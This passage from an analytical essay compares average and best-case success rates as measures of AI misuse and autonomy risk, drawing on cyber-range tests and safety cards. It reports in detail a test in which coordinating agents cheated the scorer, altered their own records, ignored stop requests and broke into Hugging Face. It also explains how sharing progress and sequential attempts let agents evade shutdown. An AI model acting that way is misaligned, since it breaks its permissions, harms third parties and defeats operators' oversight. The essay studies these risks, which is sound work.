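Now suppose each failure has a 10 percent chance of ending the campaign, perhaps because the target notices and closes the way in, or because the AI company closes the attacker's account. Call this chance d. An attempt can succeed, with probability p. It can fail and end the campaign, with probability (1 − p)·d. Or it can fail without consequences, which leaves the attacker where they started. The chance of ever succeeding is therefore

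p / (p + (1 − p)·d),

which has the same form as the formula for trusting an answer that a verifier accepts. With p = 0.02 and d = 0.1 it gives 17 percent, even for an attacker willing to go on forever. The average campaign is over after eight or nine attempts.

The table gives the chance of ever succeeding for three values of p:

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | p = 0.02 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.8 |
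|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 98% | over 99% |
| 10% | 17% | 81% | 98% |
| 50% | 4% | 46% | 89% |
| 100% | 2% | 30% | 80% |

In the bottom row the first failure ends the attack, so the attacker's chance of success is p, and pass@1 is the right measure of the risk. Detection reduces the attacker's chance of success most when the system is unreliable. Moving from the top row to the third cuts that chance from 67 to 4 percent at p = 0.02, but only from over 99 to 89 percent at p = 0.8.

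The expected cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by p, the probability that an attempt succeeds. At $5 per attempt and p = 0.02, a success costs $250 on average. If an expert must also spend $50 worth of time judging each attempt, the average rises to $2,750. An attacker who can't judge the attempts at all gains nothing by making more of them.

A more reliable system is worth a great deal to an attacker whose failures are expensive, even if each attempt is cheap. Suppose an attempt costs $5 and each failure also ruins $1,000 worth of equipment. At p = 0.02, there are on average 49 failures for every success, so a success costs $49,250. Raising p to 0.5 would cut that to $1,010.

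All this assumes that p is the same on every attempt. A system that averages 2 percent might instead always succeed against 2 percent of companies and never against the rest. Someone set on robbing one particular company would then have a 2 percent chance however often they tried. But a criminal willing to rob any company could attack a different one each time, and would again have about an 87 percent chance of at least one success against 100 companies picked at random.

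### Hacking, biological weapons and fraud

Cyberattacks often come close to meeting the conditions. A program that is supposed to open a locked system either opens it or doesn't, so the attacker can almost always tell whether it worked. Computing is cheap, and an attacker can rehearse on a private copy of the target's software, where failures do no damage and nobody is watching. Many attacks also let the attacker save progress. If an attack has ten stages and each works 70 percent of the time, an attacker who must start over after any failure completes only 3 percent of runs and needs about 115 stage attempts on average to succeed, compared with about 14 for an attacker who can retry just the failed stage. Against a live network, though, a failure may set off an alarm or lead the defenders to repair the weakness.

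Biological weapons are at the other extreme, at least for novices. A person without training can rarely tell good advice from bad, so asking a model the same question 100 times gives them 100 answers they can't choose between. They would have to test the answers in a laboratory, where each trial takes time, money and materials. If a trial took a month and cost $10,000, and one in 50 worked, a success would take about four years and cost half a million dollars on average. For a novice, how often a model's advice is right the first time therefore matters most. Peak performance is more relevant for trained experts, because they can discard bad answers.

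OpenAI reasons similarly in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model it released in September. The company is less worried about a single harmful answer getting past one layer of its biological safeguards, because it expects an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. It calls this expectation a hypothesis.

In mass fraud, pass@k hardly matters. If a gang sends 100,000 messages and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of fooling someone, there will be about 100 victims. If a better system doubles the rate, there will be about 200. The chance of at least one victim is practically 100 percent in both cases, whereas we can use pass@1 to estimate the expected harm. An elaborate fraud against a single wealthy company is more like a cyberattack, but with fewer retries, since a finance director who sees through one fake call will be suspicious of the next.

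The conditions apply to a single attacker, but a government has to consider all of them. If 1,000 people each had a single attempt at something terrible, with one chance in 1,000 of success, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one succeeded. Expensive trials and poor judgement reduce the danger from each person, but the total danger is still not small. A low pass@1 is therefore not reassuring if the potential harm is great enough.

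### The UK's hardest simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to attack without help. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest range in every run they completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

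| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |

The five hours in Constantin's title refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra also began a twelfth run, but an unrelated fault cut it short.

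The range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak route that testers had put there for models to find. The models received only a goal, to gain administrative control of the research department's systems. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this on its earlier ranges.

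Several test conditions favoured the models:

- OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the released models.
- The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team was watching or responding.
- One standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates.
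- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first.

The network was also small, with no cloud services and no real users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search. The models had no internet access, and the institute describes the results as a lower bound on their abilities. More money, better tools or a human partner could improve the results.

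Judged by the four conditions, Zero Energy let the models fail freely, because runs were cheap, the goal was easy to check, and a failure carried no penalty and alerted nobody. The two successful models didn't need that freedom, since one succeeded in all 12 of its runs and the other in all 11. With 95 percent confidence, p is above 78 percent for the first and above 76 percent for the second.

This high p comes from twelve runs against one network, Zero Energy, so it is weak evidence of how many other companies' networks the model could enter. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on a wider range of real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's system card adds that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and that neither model solved any of the seven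 hardest challenges. So the model still fails at some tasks, perhaps persistently, and Zero Energy was not hard enough to expose those failures.

### Some runs or every run

On earlier ranges, models succeeded only some of the time. In April 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. According to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later version succeeded in 6 of 10 and completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10. Yellow reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, while gentic.news reports 2 of 10.

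If failures go unnoticed, a company is not much safer from a model that succeeds 3 times in 10 than from one that always succeeds. The weaker model has an 83 percent chance of breaking in within five attempts and a 97 percent chance within ten. The company does gain time and warning, because the attacker will probably fail at least once first. If half of all failures end the campaign, the chance of a break-in falls to 46 percent.

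Against a model with p = 0.8, the same vigilance lowers the attacker's chance of success only to 89 percent, because there are few failures to notice. Defenders therefore have to catch an attack while it is succeeding. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took more than 15 hours, which gives an alert security team a fair amount of time, but Zero Energy had no such team, so we can't tell from it whether one would have noticed.

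Defenders can also use a partial success rate as an early warning. Mythos went from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10 on The Last Ones, so anyone following the tests could see the ability becoming reliable. But on Zero Energy, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded every time. Sol may have had some ability, since even 12 failures in a row would be compatible with a success rate of up to 22 percent. The institute notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

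Unreliable success costs more, though often not enough to matter. A blog post from April, *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (2026), estimates that Mythos, which succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones, needs three or four runs per success, at a total of about $2,900 to $3,500. It estimates that a human expert would do the job reliably in 14 hours for $1,750 to $2,625, and concludes that the expert is the better buy. But gentic.news reports that the institute itself put the human time at about 20 hours. At the post's hourly rates, that would cost between $2,500 and $3,800, which removes the expert's price advantage.

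The comparison also assumes that the attacker can hire such an expert. Criminals may struggle to find one, and one expert can't attack 50 companies at once.

By December the prices were much lower. Each GPT-6.2 Astra success on Zero Energy, a harder range, cost roughly $168. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the institute gives the median cost of a run and the formula requires the average. If the model had succeeded in only 3 of 10 runs at the same price per run, each success would have cost $560. For an attacker whose failures go unnoticed, low reliability only makes success a few times more expensive, and models are getting cheaper quickly enough to make up for that.

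### Who notices a failure

The evidence on whether failed attacks alert anyone is mixed. When the AI Security Institute ran AI agents against a test copy of its own systems, with the same defences as the real ones, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' actions. But AI may be worse at staying hidden than at breaking in. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all its attempts at short exercises in finding and exploiting flaws, but in only 52 percent of its attempts at those in evasion.

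The outcome of an attack depends heavily on the target. In 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA had a team of human testers use the same methods against two organisations at once, a government services body and a water company. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that staff at one organisation caught the first malicious file and took the affected machines off the network within 2 to 20 minutes. At the other, thousands of false alarms buried the real ones and nobody responded. The testers eventually read the security team's email to see whether anyone had noticed them.

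The testers took control of the main Windows network at both organisations, including the one that had caught them. In the formula, d is the chance that a failure ends the campaign, and an alarm ends it only if the defenders then keep the attacker out. If a security team notices half of all failed attacks, d may therefore be far lower than one half.

The company that runs the model may also notice an attacker's failed attempts, even if the attacker rehearses privately, because it can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. Open-weight models remove this obstacle because anyone can download them. The AI Security Institute warns that people can strip out their safeguards and run them on private systems where no one can monitor their use. *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, an article in The Decoder, reports the institute's estimate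 that open models trail closed ones in cyber abilities by four to seven months. If that lag held for Zero Energy, an open model would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. Attackers could then make as many attempts as they could afford without a provider seeing them, and open models are much cheaper to run.

### How OpenAI scores dangerous abilities

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, has two levels that trigger extra safeguards, High and Critical. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. Neither condition includes a success rate or a number of attempts. This use of "can" is close to the possibility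 view of ability, on which one success is enough, though the first condition requires success against many systems.

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating. Ruling one out requires showing that the model lacks the ability, which makes a few failures much less reassuring. OpenAI later concluded that the model met the Critical threshold.

Most of the evidence in the system card suits this kind of rule. ExploitBench, for example, contains 41 known flaws in the browser software that runs web pages' code, and a model makes five attempts at each. If any attempt takes full control, the model earns full marks for that flaw. Otherwise, its score is the share of 16 milestones that it reached in at least one attempt. If one attempt reaches six milestones and another reaches two others, the model gets credit for all eight, so its score can be higher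 than its best single attempt would earn.

GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent, even at its lowest reasoning setting. OpenAI suspects that old attacks memorized from the training data inflated the score. The model scored 39 percent on a new version of the test with flaws disclosed after that data ended, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

For some other tests, OpenAI gives both the average and the peak:

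| Test | Measure | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Pass@1 | 88.0% | 55.9% |
| SRE-Bench | Pass@4 | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| CyScenarioBench | Average success | 59% | 27% |
| CyScenarioBench | Solved at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

In SRE-Bench, models must work out what 262 finished programs do without seeing their source code. About 71 percent of Sol's failed attempts were on programs that it failed all four times, compared with 7 percent of Astra's. Retries would therefore have let an attacker overcome a far larger share of Astra's failures than of Sol's. OpenAI also adds up the tokens from all four attempts when it reports pass@4, so readers can see how many tokens the higher score required. On CyScenarioBench, a test of long attacks run by Irregular, the company estimates that Astra's cost per solution was about a third of Sol's.

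OpenAI's security experts also set GPT-6 Astra to attack a browser and an operating system. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. It broke into the browser after 29 hours, but that version turned out to lack some protections, and it needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours. One success against each target shows that the attacks are possible, which is enough to meet the threshold. Estimating an attacker's expected cost would also require the number of failures.

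The biological tests rely more on averages. The High level concerns a novice working with a known pathogen, and one of its tests has 156 questions about what went wrong in laboratory procedures. OpenAI set the threshold at 36.4 percent, the 80th-percentile score among 12 specialists with doctorates, and GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4 percent. The Critical level concerns an expert working on a new pathogen. In its tests, a model has to predict experimental results, and GPT-6 Astra scored below the threshold on all four current tests. OpenAI calls those thresholds preliminary and based them largely on experts' judgement.

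An average makes sense where a user can't tell which answer is right. OpenAI is also interested in prediction because failed experiments are costly, and a model that predicted results well would spare an expert many trials. OpenAI gives this reason for one of its tests, on whether altered viral shells used in gene therapy will assemble properly. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, goes further. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes a test called Bio-Probe, in which the model estimates the probability that an unpublished experiment will support a hypothesis. Another test measures how much of a simulated laboratory job the model can do alone, using harmless organisms. Better predictions would raise p for each trial, and automation would make trials cheaper. Either could bring biology closer to the conditions under which peak performance matters.

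Refusals complicate all these scores, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. OpenAI therefore runs the most sensitive biological tests on a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested GPT-6 Astra independently, leaves refused questions out of its scores. Both methods estimate what an attacker could get from the model if the safeguards failed.

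### Safeguards have to work every time

An attacker's peak performance depends on how reliably the safeguards work. If an attacker needs only one harmful answer in k attempts, the model has to refuse all k times, so pass^k is the right measure for the safeguards. In one OpenAI test scored this way, an automated attacker adjusts its approach as it talks with the model. At a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it gives unsafe help in none of them.

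Averages can make safeguards look stronger than they are. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 percent of attempts to hijack it with instructions hidden in web pages or documents, up from 96.23 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker making 100 attempts would succeed at least once 98 percent of the time against Sol and 19 percent of the time against Astra. With 1,000 attempts, the figure for Astra would rise to 88 percent. In practice, some attacks work much better than others, and an attacker who finds one that works can reuse it until the developer blocks it.

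Even if nobody retries, a popular model receives so many requests that very rare failures will occur. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in a million. A test with 10,000 requests would have a 99 percent chance of finding no dangerous answers, while a billion requests from the public would produce about 1,000. If a test of 10,000 requests finds none, we can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 3 in 10,000, but that could still mean up to 300,000 dangerous answers in a billion requests.

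*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) proposes a way to estimate such risks without running a billion requests. The method estimates the probability that each test request would produce a harmful response, even if that probability is tiny, instead of recording only whether it did. The paper reports that the highest probabilities in a set of requests grow predictably as the set gets larger. A developer can therefore measure them in a small set and extrapolate to the number of requests it expects from the public. The forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many requests as in the test, for behaviours including help with dangerous chemistry.

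The accuracy of such a forecast depends on how closely the test requests match real ones. Ordinary users may send requests much like those in the test, but attackers look for requests the developer didn't think of and share the ones that work. The forecast could therefore be far too low for attackers.

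## Autonomy: when failures count and when they do not

The argument for measuring autonomy risk by reliable performance is that an AI system acting alone must complete a long sequence of steps with nobody to discard its mistakes. If it is doing something its operators would forbid, one visible failure may also lead them to shut it down. An agent with a 99 percent chance of completing each step correctly and undetected would get through 500 steps less than 1 percent of the time. By this argument, a system that rarely succeeds would be fairly safe on its own but dangerous when used by a criminal, who can discard its failed attempts.

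How far these premises hold depends on the kind of autonomy risk. A system may cause an accident, knowingly act against its operators' wishes, or speed up AI development by doing the research itself.

### Accidents

Accidents happen when a system fails, so the risk depends on how often it fails, however good its best attempts are. If an agent pays 10,000 invoices a day and gets 99.9 percent of them right, it makes ten wrong payments a day. At 99.999 percent, it makes one every ten days.

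But pass^k can be misleading here because it counts all failures equally. Suppose agent A stops and asks for help on 5 percent of its jobs, which costs $20 of staff time each time. Agent B fails on only one job in 1,000, but each failure destroys records worth $50,000. Agent B has a pass^100 of 90 percent and agent A less than 1 percent. Yet failures cost an average of $1 per job with agent A and $50 with agent B. Rabanser and colleagues similarly distinguish how often a system fails from how it fails. They give the example of aviation, whose target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours does not cover late departures.

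The premise that nobody discards an agent's mistakes holds only for some uses. A programming agent can work on a copy of the software and release its changes only after they pass a set of tests. It can then fail many times without harming anyone, unless the tests miss a fault. An agent that sends money or deletes files directly has no such protection.

### Deliberate action by one agent or many

Deliberate action here means that a system knowingly does something its operators have not allowed, such as copying itself to an outside computer, whether or not it has experiences or a lasting aim. The argument is right that a single, closely watched agent would need to be consistently reliable to get away with this.

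AI companies, however, run thousands of copies of the same model. If each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of success, at least one of 1,000 will almost certainly succeed, as long as failures go unnoticed. If the copies try one after another, and the operators shut them all down as soon as they notice a failure, the detection formula for misuse applies. The chance that any copy succeeds is about 50 percent if the operators notice one failure in 100, and 2 percent if they notice half.

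Copies can do much better if they share their results. Imagine a plan with five steps, each of which an agent gets right on one attempt in ten:

| Arrangement | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| One agent attempts the whole plan | 0.001% |
| 100 agents each attempt the whole plan separately | 0.1% |
| 100 agents each try every step and share what works | over 99.9% |

With sharing, only one agent has to succeed at each step, and only once. The group can therefore complete the plan even though every member fails at nearly everything it tries. Sharing doesn't help with a persistent failure, because a step with p = 0 for one copy has p = 0 for every copy in the same circumstances.

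### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

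Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating AI agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on an improvised message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran commands on dozens of the company's servers and obtained some private data.

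The trouble began with tasks the agents could not do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may have no solution. They made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Persistent failure can therefore be harmful, because an agent that cannot do its task may try something worse instead of stopping.

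Many agents had already worked out the hidden codes by cheating. They expected the scoring software to check how they got the codes, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the agents gained nothing from the break-in.

The attack resembles the last row of the table above. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials and shared them. The next day it found a way to get private information out of the company's servers. After another agent confirmed the discovery, hundreds switched to the attack. By that afternoon, one of them had got much further into the company's systems. None of the other agents had to repeat the whole sequence.

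Even failed attempts helped the group. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test, and several passed on useful information while crashing or ending their own runs. A benchmark would count those runs only as failures, so individual success rates can understate what such a group can do. Morris and colleagues suggested that a very jagged system would need people to help with the tasks it can't do, but in July the agents got some of that help from each other.

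The group was still far from reliable. Agents got in each other's way and ignored requests to stop. They were looking for a general method of fooling the scorer but had not found one by 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. OpenAI mentions that other attempts to break into systems failed but does not say how many, so we cannot estimate p for any step.

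The agents' choices were also not independent. At most about 6 percent of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched ever used the board. But when the attack began, 533 agents had been on it for at least four hours, and more than 90 percent of them joined in, some only briefly. A test of isolated agents could therefore greatly underestimate how often they would misbehave as a group.

On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that this model came from the same family as GPT-6 Astra. Shutting down an agent therefore does not undo its progress if later agents can find what it left.

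### Whether a visible failure gets an agent stopped

The incident is also evidence against the premise that one visible failure will get an AI system stopped. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a group of ExploitGym agents that were communicating this way, but the staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI took the affected system offline and rebuilt it, which erased the messages. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new board.

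OpenAI began to halt the tests on 19 July, more than three weeks after the June alert and six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Its staff had noticed several warning signs, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand how significant the communication between agents was.

Better monitoring might have stopped the agents much sooner. OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses to read agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made that estimate in hindsight, and these agents made little effort to hide from people. Wijk and colleagues examined some of the agents' records and found that about 7 percent of those agents had altered parts of their own, always in small ways. When agents explained their interest in altering records, their aim was to fool the automatic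 scorer. A system trying to deceive its operators could be much harder to catch.

The outside investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, agreed on a fixed list of questions and could remove confidential information from the report. The investigators also relied heavily on AI to read the records, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The model behind most of the attack was unusual because OpenAI had trained it to be especially persistent and to work with other agents. But METR had already documented dozens of other incidents of agents breaking rules across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

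### Doing the task and behaving as intended

Task reliability is how consistently a system completes the work it receives. Behavioural reliability is how consistently it stays within what its operators want and allow. An agent that gives up on an impossible task and says so has behaved well, even though it failed at the task. An agent that steals the answers to a test has behaved badly, even if it passes.

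A system can improve in one respect and not the other. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wants. He says it also often goes beyond its assignment and is very good at producing what an AI grader will score highly. This is one blogger's judgement, though he reports that most feedback from other users was also negative.

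Greater task reliability makes accidents less likely but can make deliberate harm more likely, because the chance of deliberate harm is the chance that a system attempts something forbidden multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. If an agent makes such an attempt on one run in 1,000 and succeeds one time in ten, harm occurs once in 10,000 runs. A model that succeeds nine times in ten would cause harm nine times as often, unless its developer also reduced the attempts to one run in 9,000.

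A low success rate may be acceptable in automated research because researchers can discard the failed attempts. But discarding a run doesn't undo a break-in that happened during it, and a thousand well-behaved runs do not make up for one that does lasting damage. Behavioural reliability therefore needs a worst-case standard even where task reliability doesn't.

Misbehaviour can also spread from one agent to others. In July, one agent hesitated because it recognised that running commands on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as permission. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data, but the attack continued without them. The agents' average behaviour would have been a poor guide to what the group did.

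After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to break into the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. Running the model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could cut the rate more than a hundredfold, but that may not be enough for a system that runs very often. If the rate fell from 4 percent to 0.04 percent, 30,000 runs would still include about 12 attempts, and in July a single agent's request for help started the main message board.

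A worst-case standard can't require proof that a system will never misbehave. By the rule of three, a developer would need about three million runs without misbehaviour to be 95 percent confident that the rate of misbehaviour was below one in a million, and that result would apply only to the conditions it had tested. The developer can instead search for the conditions that bring out the worst behaviour, such as impossible tasks or contact with other agents, and judge the system by how much damage it could do there. It can also add barriers so that a single lapse is not enough to cause a disaster.

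### AI systems that do AI research

If AI systems can improve AI systems, progress may become too fast for people to manage safely. Peak performance may be enough to create this risk. Suppose agents propose 1,000 changes to a training method and only 20 of them help. If an accurate test that takes little computing time can find those 20, a 2 percent success rate would be very useful, because the company could keep them and lose only the computing time it used on the other 980.

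Models already do some of this work. The Memo, a newsletter about AI, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by itself carried out the later stages of training another model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Sol scored about 58 percent on OpenAI's index of AI research tasks, 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5.

Some research is hard to check. In tests such as RE-Bench and MLE-Bench, agents try to improve a fixed score, so the tests leave out the choice of which hypothesis to investigate. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes an alternative in which researchers who had spent months on a question grade an agent's work on it. The study covered only five runs and two papers because expert judgement is scarce. Some ideas can also only be tested with a full-scale training run, which even a rich company cannot repeat a hundred times. For research this hard to check, the success rate of a single attempt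 matters much more.

Even a test that is easy to run can select for the wrong behaviour. In one training run, an agent had to recreate a software package, but it obtained the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a run that contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and that training then reinforced the cheating. Keeping the highest-scoring attempts can therefore produce models that are more capable but behave worse. Peak performance may determine how fast automated research moves, but the models that research produces must still behave acceptably even in the worst case.

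### Whether worst-case measures are cautious

In *On Jaggedness* (May 2026), Coey points out that some people judge AI by its best performance and others by its worst. The first group sees rapid progress because the best results keep improving, while the second sees little because each new model still gets some simple things wrong. Coey argues that neither approach is always right. Best-case performance matters in mathematics, where one correct proof settles a question. Worst-case performance matters in conversations with users, because one that triggers a user's psychosis can be a disaster however well the others went.

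Coey calls worst-case performance a lagging indicator and "closer to the opposite of caution". Suppose a system's four abilities are at 0.2, 1, 5 and 20 times the human level, and all of them double every year. The weakest will reach the human level after about two years and four months, when the strongest will be at 100 times that level. Anyone who waited for the weakest ability to catch up before taking the system seriously would have waited far too long.

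This argument about a system's worst tasks also applies to its worst attempts. The curves fitted to METR's data suggest that the 99% time horizon trails the 50% horizon by two years or more. If so, a government that waited for 99% reliability would act at least two years after the agents began to succeed half the time.

Coey is right about measures of dangerous ability but not about measures of safe behaviour. He mentions minimax, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If the worry is that a system could break into a power station, the worst outcome is that it is more capable than it seems from its failures, so a cautious developer would look at its best attempts. The developer would look at its worst behaviour to judge whether it might break a rule or give a dangerous answer. Both measures should therefore be used for the same system.

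### The case that unreliability limits AI's effects

Rabanser and colleagues expect unreliability to keep holding AI back. They think agents that act alone in high-stakes settings need to succeed between 99.9 and 99.999 percent of the time before their unpredictable failures stop mattering, and that agents based on language models are not on track to reach that level. They suggest unreliability could be one reason AI has not yet transformed the labour market as some people predicted. Tools whose output a person reviews can be less reliable, so their benefits may arrive earlier.

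They also explain how they might be wrong. If reliability kept rising in a straight line, it would reach 100 percent in three years. They reject that projection because they expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be about as hard as the one before. Going from 90 to 99.999 percent reliability takes four such reductions, which would take six years if each took 18 months.

Coey gives a reason to expect faster change. He treats an agent's work as a chain of tasks that must all succeed. An agent with a 99 percent chance of succeeding at each of four tasks and a 30 percent chance at a fifth will complete the chain only 29 percent of the time. If redesigning the work or giving the fifth task to a person raises that task's success rate to 95 percent, the rate for the whole chain rises to 91 percent. Coey expects companies to reorganise jobs in this way because they can then benefit from AI's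 strengths long before its weaknesses disappear. This is harder in jobs whose easy and difficult parts cannot be separated.

Unreliability is most likely to limit AI where somebody has to trust it before it can act. A hospital that sees an agent make mistakes may refuse to use it, which delays the benefits but also prevents accidents. This protection depends on people actually refusing to use unreliable agents. It is weaker against deliberate action. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were part of an internal test and had no customers to satisfy. Unreliability also offers little protection against rapid AI research where companies can easily discard failed experiments.

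### Which measure fits which risk

The table below covers both autonomy and misuse risks. In the row on staying within permissions, a failure is a breach of the rules. In the other rows, a failure is an unsuccessful attempt at whatever the system or its user is trying to do.

| Risk | Are retries possible? | Can success be checked? | Cost of a failure | Fitting measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident with lasting damage | No | Often only afterwards | The harm itself | How often the worst failures occur and how severe they are |
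| Accident that a test can catch in time | Yes | Yes, if the test is good | Small | How often the test misses a fault |
| Deliberate action by one closely watched agent | Hardly | Usually | Shutdown | Chance of completing the whole plan unnoticed |
| Deliberate action by many poorly watched agents | Yes | Usually | Small, and others may learn from it | Pass@k, for each step if agents share results |
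| AI research with cheap experiments | Yes | Yes | Computing time | Pass@k |
| AI research that is open-ended or needs large experiments | Few | Slowly, by experts | High | Pass@1 |
| Staying within permissions, in any kind of work | No, a breach cannot be discarded | Not reliably | Up to a catastrophe | Worst behaviour under the hardest conditions found |
| Cyberattack that the attacker can rehearse in private | Yes | Yes | Small | Pass@k |
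| Cyberattack on an alert target | Few | Yes | Detection | Close to pass@1 |
| Biological weapon made by a novice | Few | Rarely without a laboratory | Months and materials | Pass@1 |
| Mass fraud | Yes, with new victims | Yes | Almost nothing | Pass@1 multiplied by the number of attempts |
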